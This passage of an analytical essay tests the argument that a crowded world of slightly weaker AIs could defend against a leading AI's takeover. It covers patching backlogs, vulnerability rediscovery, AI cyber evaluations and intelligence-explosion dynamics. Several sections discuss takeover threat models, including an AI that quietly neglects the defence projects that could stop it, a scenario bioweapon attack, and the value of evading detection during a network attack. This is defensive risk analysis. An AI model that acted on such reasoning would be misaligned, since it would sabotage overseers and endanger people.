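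| Cyber | Moderate for causing disruption, but large for lasting control, because defenders can disconnect systems and use backups. | High. The quality of defences varies widely, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole attack on its real targets. |
| Capture of institutions | Possibly small compared with the rest of the world. The AI needs a clear advantage over the few people and systems that oversee it. | Very high. Control may collapse if people stop obeying, and one captured state still faces the others. |
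| A single destructive threat | Fairly small for avoiding shutdown, but very large for ruling. | High. The result depends on whether people believe the threat and whether the AI could survive carrying it out. |

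## Whether a fast but continuous rise leaves time to build defences

The advantage an AI would need for a takeover depends partly on how well everyone else has prepared. The third premise of the crowded-world argument is that people will already have used weaker AI to strengthen their defences and institutions. But this takes time, because people have to find each flaw and then deploy the fix, and a continuous takeoff could be over within months.

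### Buterin's case for a well-defended world

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and decides in mid-2030 that people are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread quietly until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the few survivors.

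Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a reply that July, which Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered in the comments. Buterin mainly objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thought this was inconsistent with the scenario's forecast of cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

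He proposed several measures against disease, and their effects multiply. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so they can isolate, might cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these rough guesses give an 18-fold reduction. If each person with a new disease would otherwise infect 15 others, for example, all the measures together would lower that number to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. Without the changes to buildings, the number would be about 3.3 and the disease would keep spreading.

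Buterin also expects software security to favour defenders eventually, because developers with good enough AI can find the flaws in a program before they release it. Part of his evidence is a chart of falling bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, which is weak support for such a large claim. He accepts that an attacker who had the only superintelligent bug finder would do well for a while. He wants politicians and civil servants to resist persuasion with the help of AI advisers that are loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them.

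He doesn't think people would win easily, and he calls a war fought with engineered diseases extremely dangerous whatever anyone does. But incomplete defences could still help, since an AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. He also admits that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timetable in today's world, but he argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit filters and lamps in buildings by then.

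Kokotajlo agreed that a company with a friendly AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular plan, such as a bioweapon, in time, but he expected the leading companies to have merged with their competitors or put them out of business before then. He also thought defenders six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected making an AI safe to delay a company by more than that.

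Davidson questioned the six-month figure. He expected both a takeover and the installation of physical infrastructure to take years, so a six-month delay seemed fine to him. This answer is good if the attacker has to build factories while the defenders are fitting air filters, but weaker if the AI can take over through existing computers and institutions. In that case, only the defenders have to wait for construction.

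Kokotajlo also distinguished between surviving an attack and stopping a takeover. He argued that even if France's power grid could resist hacking by a superintelligent AI, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China. Buterin's measures would make it harder to kill everyone, but they might not prevent an AI from controlling the survivors.

The dangerous AI might also be the one designing the defences. Kokotajlo imagined it running many impressive defence projects and neglecting only those that could stop it. Davidson suggested that employees compare the AI's 50 best ideas with 50 from human experts and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that enough employees would ever agree on what the omission meant.

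Yudkowsky, commenting before he had read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of "AI-induced psychosis", the delusions some people develop while using chatbots. This is only one missing product, so it is weak evidence that people would neglect more important defences.

Buterin said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that his hopes for balance would fail if AIs grew faster than exponentially. If every AI grows exponentially, he said, the ratios of power between them stay the same. With faster growth, a small lead widens, and a defender who started only slightly behind would fall further behind while still installing the filters.

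### From finding a flaw to closing it

Some figures exist for how long it takes to harden software. Somebody has to notice a danger, find the flaw, write a fix, install it on every affected machine and check that it works.

People sometimes notice a danger years in advance. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H had by then invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. The larger official response came after the danger was obvious. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious flaws. About three months later, the United States government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to speed up repairs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for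 the AI Era* (2026).

AI has shortened the search for flaws more than any other step. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* describes an earlier Anthropic model that found a flaw in the Firefox browser in twenty minutes.

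Writing the fix takes longer, averaging two weeks for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Installing it can take longer still. Gunnar Hellekson, an executive at the software company Red Hat, estimated that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). His estimate is not a study, and Red Hat is part of a commercial effort to supply patches. Checking adds delay, because Anthropic or an outside firm usually reproduces each flaw before reporting it, and companies test patches before installing them in case they break something.

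Attackers can work much faster. Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council. By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch becomes available. A company that takes 40 days to install a patch finishes about five days before the details can be published, and attackers can work out the flaw sooner by studying the patch.

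Finding software flaws faster speeds up only part of the defence, because people still have to install the fixes. Suppose it takes 30 days to find a flaw, 14 to write the fix and 40 to install it, or 84 days in all. If AI did the first two steps instantly, the process would still take 40 days, about half as long as before. To make it ten times as fast, people would also have to install the fix in about eight days. AI can help them test a patch, but a hospital still has to decide when it can safely restart its machines.

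### Giving defenders a head start

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The programme began with about 50 partners, including Apple and Google. In June the company added about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI set up its own restricted programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, and later limited access to the most powerful cyber features of GPT-6 Astra.

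In little more than a month, Anthropic's partners found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. By 22 May, reviewers had examined 1,752 of the serious ones and judged about 91% to be real.

Repairs were much slower. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 75. It was too early to judge the programme, because most of the 90-day period remained. But counts for flaws of all severities show that the backlog kept growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May figures from the company's public tracking page, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

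| Date in 2026 | Flaws disclosed to open-source projects | Known to be patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Over those five months or so, Anthropic disclosed about 650 flaws a month and learned of about 100 patches a month. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

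The number of repairs is in dispute. VulnCheck (2026), a security company, counted 202 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public ledger in September. By November its count had risen only to 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the gap between 217 and Anthropic's 629 may come from repairs that developers made without announcing them, since Anthropic looks for such patches itself. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches in the May figures suspicious and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without publishing the details.

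Not every report describes something that needs fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through the programme and examined 34. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six low-severity ones. This makes the backlog less alarming, but maintainers have to read false reports before dismissing them. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that it used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70.

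Often very few people are available to read these reports. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so that they could catch up. In October the company said that its own capacity to check findings was also a bottleneck. It had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

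Organisations repairing their own code have fixed flaws much faster. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses being able to change their own code directly, whereas open-source repairs usually go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Weaker AI can therefore harden some systems very quickly when the people using it have the authority and staff to make the changes.

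Those outside these programmes could not search their own systems with Mythos Preview. They benefited when a partner repaired software they also used, but they had to wait for the patch. A patch could even make organisations that were slow to install it less safe for a time, because attackers could use it to find the flaw. According to IT Brew, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned that attackers would benefit disproportionately because companies' patching processes were not designed for so many flaws.

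Access can also end suddenly. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, in June, but soon disabled customer access when the American government applied export controls to it. A company that had built its defences around the model would have had to find another at short notice.

### Defences that need factories and consent

A software patch reaches its users over the internet, but air filters have to come from a factory, and somebody has to install and maintain them in each building. Replacing old control equipment in a power station means ordering new hardware and choosing a time to interrupt the supply. Stockpiles of masks and medicines take manufacturing capacity, storage and money. AI could speed up the design of all these things, and might later speed up production by running more of the factories, but people would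 still have to build and install the defences before they protected anyone.

Bernardi and colleagues use the term *adaptation* for measures that reduce the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. Their examples for an attack on critical infrastructure include better detection of intruders, AI that finds and patches flaws, plans to restart the power grid quickly, and backup power for hospitals. Backup generators are particularly useful when there is little time to study a threat, because they work whichever flaw the attacker exploited, but hospitals have to buy them beforehand.

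People may agree on the danger and still act slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Useful action on AI would require governments, companies and often the public to agree on what to do, and it would require institutions with enough money and technical skill to do it. Some measures would need several countries to cooperate. The link between cause and harm is often less direct for AI than for smoking, so people have more to disagree about.

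In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this asymmetric acceleration. Technology may speed up tenfold, but people won't think or reach agreement ten times as fast. The paper compares the effect to living through the past century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

One of their examples comes from the Covid pandemic. The American drug regulator held its meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. Regulations require at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which may have contributed to the delay. If technology were advancing ten times as fast, as much would change during that month as now changes in ten months.

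Legislatures can reduce some of these delays by shortening notice periods or authorising emergency measures in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of AI in government before rapid progress begins. But the rules exist partly to give outsiders time to object, and removing them could also make it easier for a dangerous AI to win approval for something nobody had examined properly.

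### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a capability first appears in the leading models and when it becomes widely available. During this period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner expects the buffer to end because reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Keeping such models away from everyone indefinitely would require more and more surveillance. Toner prefers to delay their spread for a limited time and to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparations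 can start sooner.

A calculation shows how much the buffer's length matters. Suppose people fix half of the remaining exposed systems every *H* months, and the buffer lasts *B* months. The share fixed by the end is 1 − 2^(−*B*/*H*). The figures below are invented, although four months is close to the recent lag between the best closed and open models.

| Case (illustrative) | Buffer | Time to fix half of what remains | Share fixed by the end |
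|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 4 months | 2 months | 75% |
| AI progress runs 10 times faster | 0.4 months | 2 months | 13% |
| AI progress runs 10 times faster and fixing 5 times faster | 0.4 months | 0.4 months | 50% |
| Both run 10 times faster | 0.4 months | 0.2 months | 75% |

AI progress is equally continuous in all four cases, so a continuous rise supports the third premise only if hardening speeds up about as much as capability does. A buffer of 0.4 months is about 12 days, which is shorter than the notice period for a meeting of an FDA advisory committee.

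The calculation assumes the lag between the leading models and widely available ones shrinks as progress speeds up. If the lag stayed at four months, people could fix more systems, but the leading AI would also be much further ahead of them.

The calculation also assumes that fixing continues at a steady rate, which is optimistic because people usually repair well-maintained systems first and leave the ones nobody looks after. Even at a steady rate, reducing the exposed share to about one in a thousand would take ten halvings, or 20 months at the starting pace. That might still not be enough if the attacker needs only one way in, although defenders can limit the damage by separating their networks.

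Toner doubts that her strategy would be enough if several new threats arrived together within a few years. She also says it is meant for misuse by people, and is much less confident that it would help against takeover by an AI. One reason it might not help is that the buffer starts when the leading models acquire a capability, and one of those models could attempt a takeover. Defenders would then have had no time to prepare for that capability, unless they had seen signs of it in a weaker predecessor.

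Defensive work done before AI progress speeds up would help whichever model attacked. If people had already fixed 75% of exposed systems when the faster period began, about 22% would still be exposed at the end, even in the table's second case, with a buffer of 0.4 months and no faster fixing. That compares with 87% if they had waited until then to start.

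## Finding software flaws: a leading AI against weaker defenders

Even well-prepared defenders will miss some software flaws, so an attacking AI's success depends largely on whether it can find them. Software security is the best-measured contest for judging how much a small lead in AI would help. Since at least 2005, researchers have studied how often two people find the same flaw, and a British government institute now tests how well AI models can attack computer networks.

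### Whether flaws run out

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether software flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, people can find and fix nearly all the flaws in a program, leaving few for an attacker to find later. If they are dense, fixing one hardly changes an attacker's chance of finding another. Defenders whose AI is slightly weaker than the attacker's would therefore be much safer if flaws are sparse.

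*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, cites experts who disagree about how common software flaws are. In 2014 Dan Geer argued that flaws were sparse enough for the American government to corner the market in them, while Schneier thought they were plentiful. In his dissertation, Andy Ozment found some evidence for Geer's view. People seemed to be discovering flaws in the OpenBSD operating system at a falling rate, as one would expect if the supply were running low.

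But the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was also in OpenBSD. One old flaw doesn't show that many remain, but it suggests that the rate may also have fallen because people had found most of the flaws their methods could reach. Better AI could then find flaws that those methods couldn't, so the relevant number is how many the strongest AI could find and use.

For a large program this number could be in the hundreds. Ablon and Bogart cite research on OpenBSD that put the density of reported flaws at up to 0.033 per thousand lines of code. At the top of that range, a program of ten million lines would have 330. Mozilla fixed a similar number, 271, in one version of Firefox, although outsiders had been searching the browser for years. Companies also keep introducing new flaws as they write new code.

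### How often people found the same flaw

Nobody knows how many flaws a program has, so researchers have studied *rediscovery*, where two parties independently find the same flaw. If separate searchers keep finding the same flaws, there are probably few that they can find. If they rarely do, the program may have many flaws, or the flaws may be very hard to find.

In 2017, before AI could do much of this work, two studies measured rediscovery, which is how often someone else finds a flaw that one group already knows about. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 exploits, or code that takes advantage of a flaw, from a private group they call BUSBY. The exploits all used flaws that had no public fix when BUSBY found them between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stockpile in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40%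 over the whole 14 years. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked only at serious flaws and counted those that two different parties had reported to the software's developers. The rates they found were mostly higher.

| Software | Flaws studied | Flaws with a second independent report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
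| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low. Once a fix is public, anyone else who finds the flaw has little reason to report it. Developers also keep poor records of duplicates. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records list only one. Other errors made earlier estimates too high. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues counted repeated reports from Google's automatic testing system as rediscoveries. Correcting such mistakes lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

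The two studies differ mainly because they looked at different groups of people searching for flaws. BUSBY chose flaws for use in operations and kept them secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different techniques. Many people in the other study searched the same popular programs and had a reason to report what they found, because the major developers pay rewards.

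Part of the gap may also come from how Ablon and Bogart summarised their data. Their 5.76% is the median of yearly results that varied widely. They separately estimated that a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average, using the 127 exploits for which they had good dates and assuming that the chance of discovery stays constant. At that rate, outsiders would find about 13% of flaws within a year, close to the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found. But they would find only about 4% in the first 90 days, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android within three months.

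BUSBY is the more relevant case for the crowded-world argument, because an AI planning an attack would also keep its discoveries secret. Even after 14 years, the rest of the world had found fewer than half of the group's flaws. Human defenders were therefore far from finding everything that one skilled, secretive group could find. AI has made searching far faster, but it could also change how often two searchers find the same flaw.

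### Overlap between AI finders

No study as large as those from 2017 seems to have counted how often AI finders discover the same flaws, but people who maintain software reported a great deal of overlap in 2026. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using AI had reported the same flaws during the embargo period, when those who know of a flaw keep it secret until a fix is ready. Another participant in the same online discussion concluded that developers should treat any flaw found with AI as already public.

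Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in that discussion that people had reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security flaws more than once. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" from different people finding the same things with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

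Bagnall's estimate of a third for Samba is well above the 12.7% from 2017, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. The estimate covers one project, and more people reporting flaws would produce more duplicates even if nobody used AI. Still, people who ask the same few models similar questions are likely to get similar answers.

None of this shows how much a leading AI's discoveries would overlap with those of weaker ones, because the people sending these reports mostly had access to similar models. A new model that its developer has kept private might find every flaw the public models find and many more, or it might search in quite different places.

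### What a small margin is worth

A simple model shows why the overlap matters. Suppose a system has *N* usable flaws. Defenders find and fix a share *d* of them before the attack, and the attacker finds a share *a*.

If the two searches are independent, the defenders are as likely to have fixed a flaw the attacker finds as any other flaw. The attacker then has *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws that are still open. If the attacker finds everything the defenders find and more, it has *N* × (*a* − *d*). For example, if there are 100 flaws and the attacker finds 90% of them while the defenders find 80%, the attacker is left with 18 flaws in the first case and 10 in the second. The worst case for the defenders is 20, when the attacker has found every flaw they missed.

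How much a lead helps the attacker depends on which case is closer to the truth. Suppose the attacker is no better than the defenders, and both find 80% of the flaws. In the nested case, the attacker has no flaws left to exploit, so its whole advantage came from being ahead. In the independent case, it still has 16, only two fewer than when it was ahead. Being nearly as good as the attacker therefore protects defenders only if both sides tend to find the same flaws.

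The overlap that maintainers complain about is therefore partly good news, but it also reduces the value of having many defenders. If two independent teams each find 80% of the flaws, together they find 96%, and the attacker's 18 usable flaws fall to 3.6. A third independent team would bring the number below one. If all three teams run the same model and find the same 80%, the second and third add nothing. Having many defenders is much more useful if their AI systems differ enough to miss different flaws.

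The number of flaws matters as much as the lead. The table below shows what happens as *N* grows with the attacker held at 90%.

| Usable flaws (illustrative) | Left to the attacker if defenders find 80%: nested | Left to the attacker if defenders find 80%: independent | Lead that leaves one flaw: nested | Share defenders must fix to leave one flaw: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 10 percentage points | 88.9% |
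| 100 | 10 | 18 | 1 percentage point | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 180 | 0.1 percentage points | 99.9% |

In the nested case, if there are ten flaws, defenders who are ten percentage points behind leave one open. If there are a thousand, being a tenth of a point behind is enough to leave one open. So if flaws are dense and an attacker needs only one to get in, even a very small lead is dangerous.

But one flaw is often not enough, because well-designed systems have several layers of protection. Suppose a system has three layers, each with a single usable flaw. With the same shares as before, the chance that the attacker has found a given flaw and the defenders have not is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. If the layers are independent, the chance that all three are open to the attacker is 0.18³, or about 0.6%.

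Layers are a strong defence in this example only while each has few flaws. With ten flaws in each layer, the chance that at least one is open rises to 86% per layer, and all three layers are open 64% of the time. The layers also need to be independent. If the same component protects all three, a single flaw in it opens them all, and the chance goes back to 18%. Defenders who check every layer with the same AI might be closer to this situation than they realise, because they could miss the same kind of flaw in every layer.

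The number of targets also affects the result. Among 1,000 organisations with three single-flaw layers each, about six would have all three layers open. The other 994 would keep the attacker out, but some attackers may not need to get into any particular organisation.

### Advantages on each side

Defenders can often see more of the software than the attacker can. A company has the source code of its own programs, while an outsider may have only the compiled versions. This doesn't help with open-source software, whose code anyone can read, or against an AI that already works inside the company.

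Defenders may also get the best model first, as they did with Mythos Preview. But the crowded-world argument is about an attack by the leading AI. Defenders might have searched for flaws with its predecessor, or with the same model before it turned against them. If they used the same model, they could not be sure it had reported every flaw it found.

The defenders' most general advantage is computing power, since together they may have far more than the attacker. Suppose the attacker's AI has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw each time it searches, and the defenders' AI has a 10% chance. If the searches are independent, the attacker has an 83% chance of finding the flaw in five searches, while the defenders have an 88% chance of finding it in twenty.

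But searching repeatedly won't reveal a flaw that the weaker AI has no chance of finding. And if there are 100 flaws like the one in this example, the attacker would still have about ten that the defenders had missed.

Formal verification could give defenders a more lasting advantage. It means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires. A sound proof rules out every flaw of the kinds the specification covers, so even a much stronger AI would find none of them. It doesn't protect against flaws the specification fails to cover, or against attacks through hardware, people or unverified software.

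Attackers need fewer successes than defenders. Eric Rescorla's paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) reports earlier research concluding that a defender has to work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent a single break-in. It also cites an argument that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns, once the most obvious flaws are gone. Partly for this reason, Ablon and Bogart advise defenders to assume that someone will get in and to design systems that limit the damage.

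Many systems also still have flaws that someone found long ago. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if nobody maintains the product any more, because no fix will ever come. Other flaws survive only in older versions that people still use. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) reports on an official review of that year's attacks by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The review found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after it becomes public. In the example above, all 90 flaws that the attacker found are still open on a machine where nobody has installed any fixes.

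### Tests of AI attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies a time horizon like METR's to cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) defines this horizon as the longest task at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two models it tested that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not yet tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

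The tests had become too easy to settle the question. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had to limit each model to reading and writing 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task, because without the limit the success rates were too high to calculate a task length.

AISI also runs longer tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first AI to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability*. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The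 newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both versions had the same name, so someone watching only for new releases could have missed the improvement. The results also make the defenders' advantage in computing power look smaller. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges and expected performance to keep improving with more. It found that recent models gained the most from larger token budgets. If that pattern holds, an attacker with the best model would get more from each extra chip than defenders with older models.

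### How far behind freely available models are

The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported for open-weight models was in general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

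GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was the stronger of the two. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and on the ranges it matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on short tasks but did worse on the range than a model released seven months before it.

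If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a delay of four to seven months means the leader can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The gap between the shares *a* and *d* in the model above also depends on how hard the flaws are to find. The shares could be almost equal if most flaws are either easy for both sides or too hard for both, and far apart if there are many flaws that the leader can find but the defenders can't.

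As with general capability, the gap to the best closed model was wider than the lag in months suggests. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after Mythos Preview, but its closest match on short tasks was a model from before Mythos Preview's jump in capability. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make a similar jump. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* (2026), a later open model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks in a joint British and American test.

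In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled while Opus 4.6 went further. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep up a long plan. But on short jobs near the start of the attack, the two would have looked about equally good. This suggests, as did the earlier 50-step example, that a modest gap matters less on short defensive jobs than in a long attack.

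Cheap open models also let defenders search more often. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek would cost as much as one with Opus. Running many searches could help defenders find the flaws that DeepSeek can find, as long as people can review the results. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) warns that each report may take hours or days to evaluate. Attackers can download the same models, and AISI found that the models' safeguards did little to hinder its tests.

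### What the tests leave out

All these tests measure only attackers. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. The models also start with access to the network, so they don't have to break in. AISI planted flaws in the simulated networks that a real organisation might have fixed. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against defended systems, and it plans to add active defences.

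Even weak detection could make a large difference over a long attack. Suppose an AI can complete all 32 steps, but each step has a 5% chance of alerting someone who can stop it. If the chances are independent, the AI gets through unnoticed only 19% of the time. A stealthier AI that cut the chance to 1% per step would get through 72% of the time. A lead in avoiding detection could therefore matter more than a lead in finding flaws, but AISI's published tests do not measure how well an AI avoids detection.

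They also do not pit one AI against another. A direct test of the crowded-world argument would give defenders a six-month-old model, the source code, more computing power and time to install fixes, and then let the newest model attack. This would measure how much a six-month lead is worth, at least in this kind of conflict.

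## Whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips

A lead of a few months gives a much larger advantage if AI progress speeds up and the followers stay the same number of months behind. This speed-up could begin once AI systems do AI research themselves.

A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, without more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that it would not require a sudden jump in capability. A slightly weaker AI would still come before each stronger one, as the first premise of the crowded-world argument requires, but people might have only weeks to use the weaker AI to prepare for the stronger one.

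### The feedback loop

Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including training methods, training data and the tools that let a model act on a computer. Better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. Forecasters multiply physical computing power by software efficiency and call the result *effective compute*. A developer that doubles its software efficiency can train a model as if it had twice as many chips.

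Until recently, human researchers found nearly all of these improvements. If AI systems did the work, each improvement would let the developer run more copies of them on the same chips or make each copy better at research. Either way, the next improvement would come sooner than it otherwise would have.

Research labour could rise sharply at the start, because the chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that a leading developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies in 2025, and many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do the whole job might need a lot of computing time. If it needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

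Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Eth and Davidson use a simple example to show how this can cancel out the feedback. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. In one version, each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and in the other it takes one and a half times as many.

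| Doubling of efficiency (illustrative) | AIs at work | Papers needed if research gets harder quickly | Months taken | Papers needed if research gets harder slowly | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both versions, but the number of AIs doubles each time. Progress slows down if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time, and speeds up if it less than doubles. In the version that speeds up, all the doublings together take no more than eight months, however many there are, so efficiency would become infinite in the eighth month. That can't happen, because software must have some limit, and progress would slow as it got close.

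### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this condition. With chips and human researchers held fixed, AI progress accelerates if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the amount of efficiency that research adds each month by more than 1%. If that amount also rises by 1%, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If it rises by less, the percentage rate falls.

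Every route by which efficiency affects the pace counts towards the total. One is direct, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. Another runs through AI capability: better algorithms make more capable AI, which does better research. To find the strength of a route, one multiplies the effects along it, and then adds the routes together:

direct effect of efficiency on the pace + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on the pace) > 1

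Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the pace by 0.3%. Suppose it also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the pace by 0.4%. The total is 0.3 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.1, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If AI still had to wait for human judgement on many questions, each 1% of capability might raise the pace by only 0.3%. The total would then be 0.9, and the acceleration would fade.

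A machine that could design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improved. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

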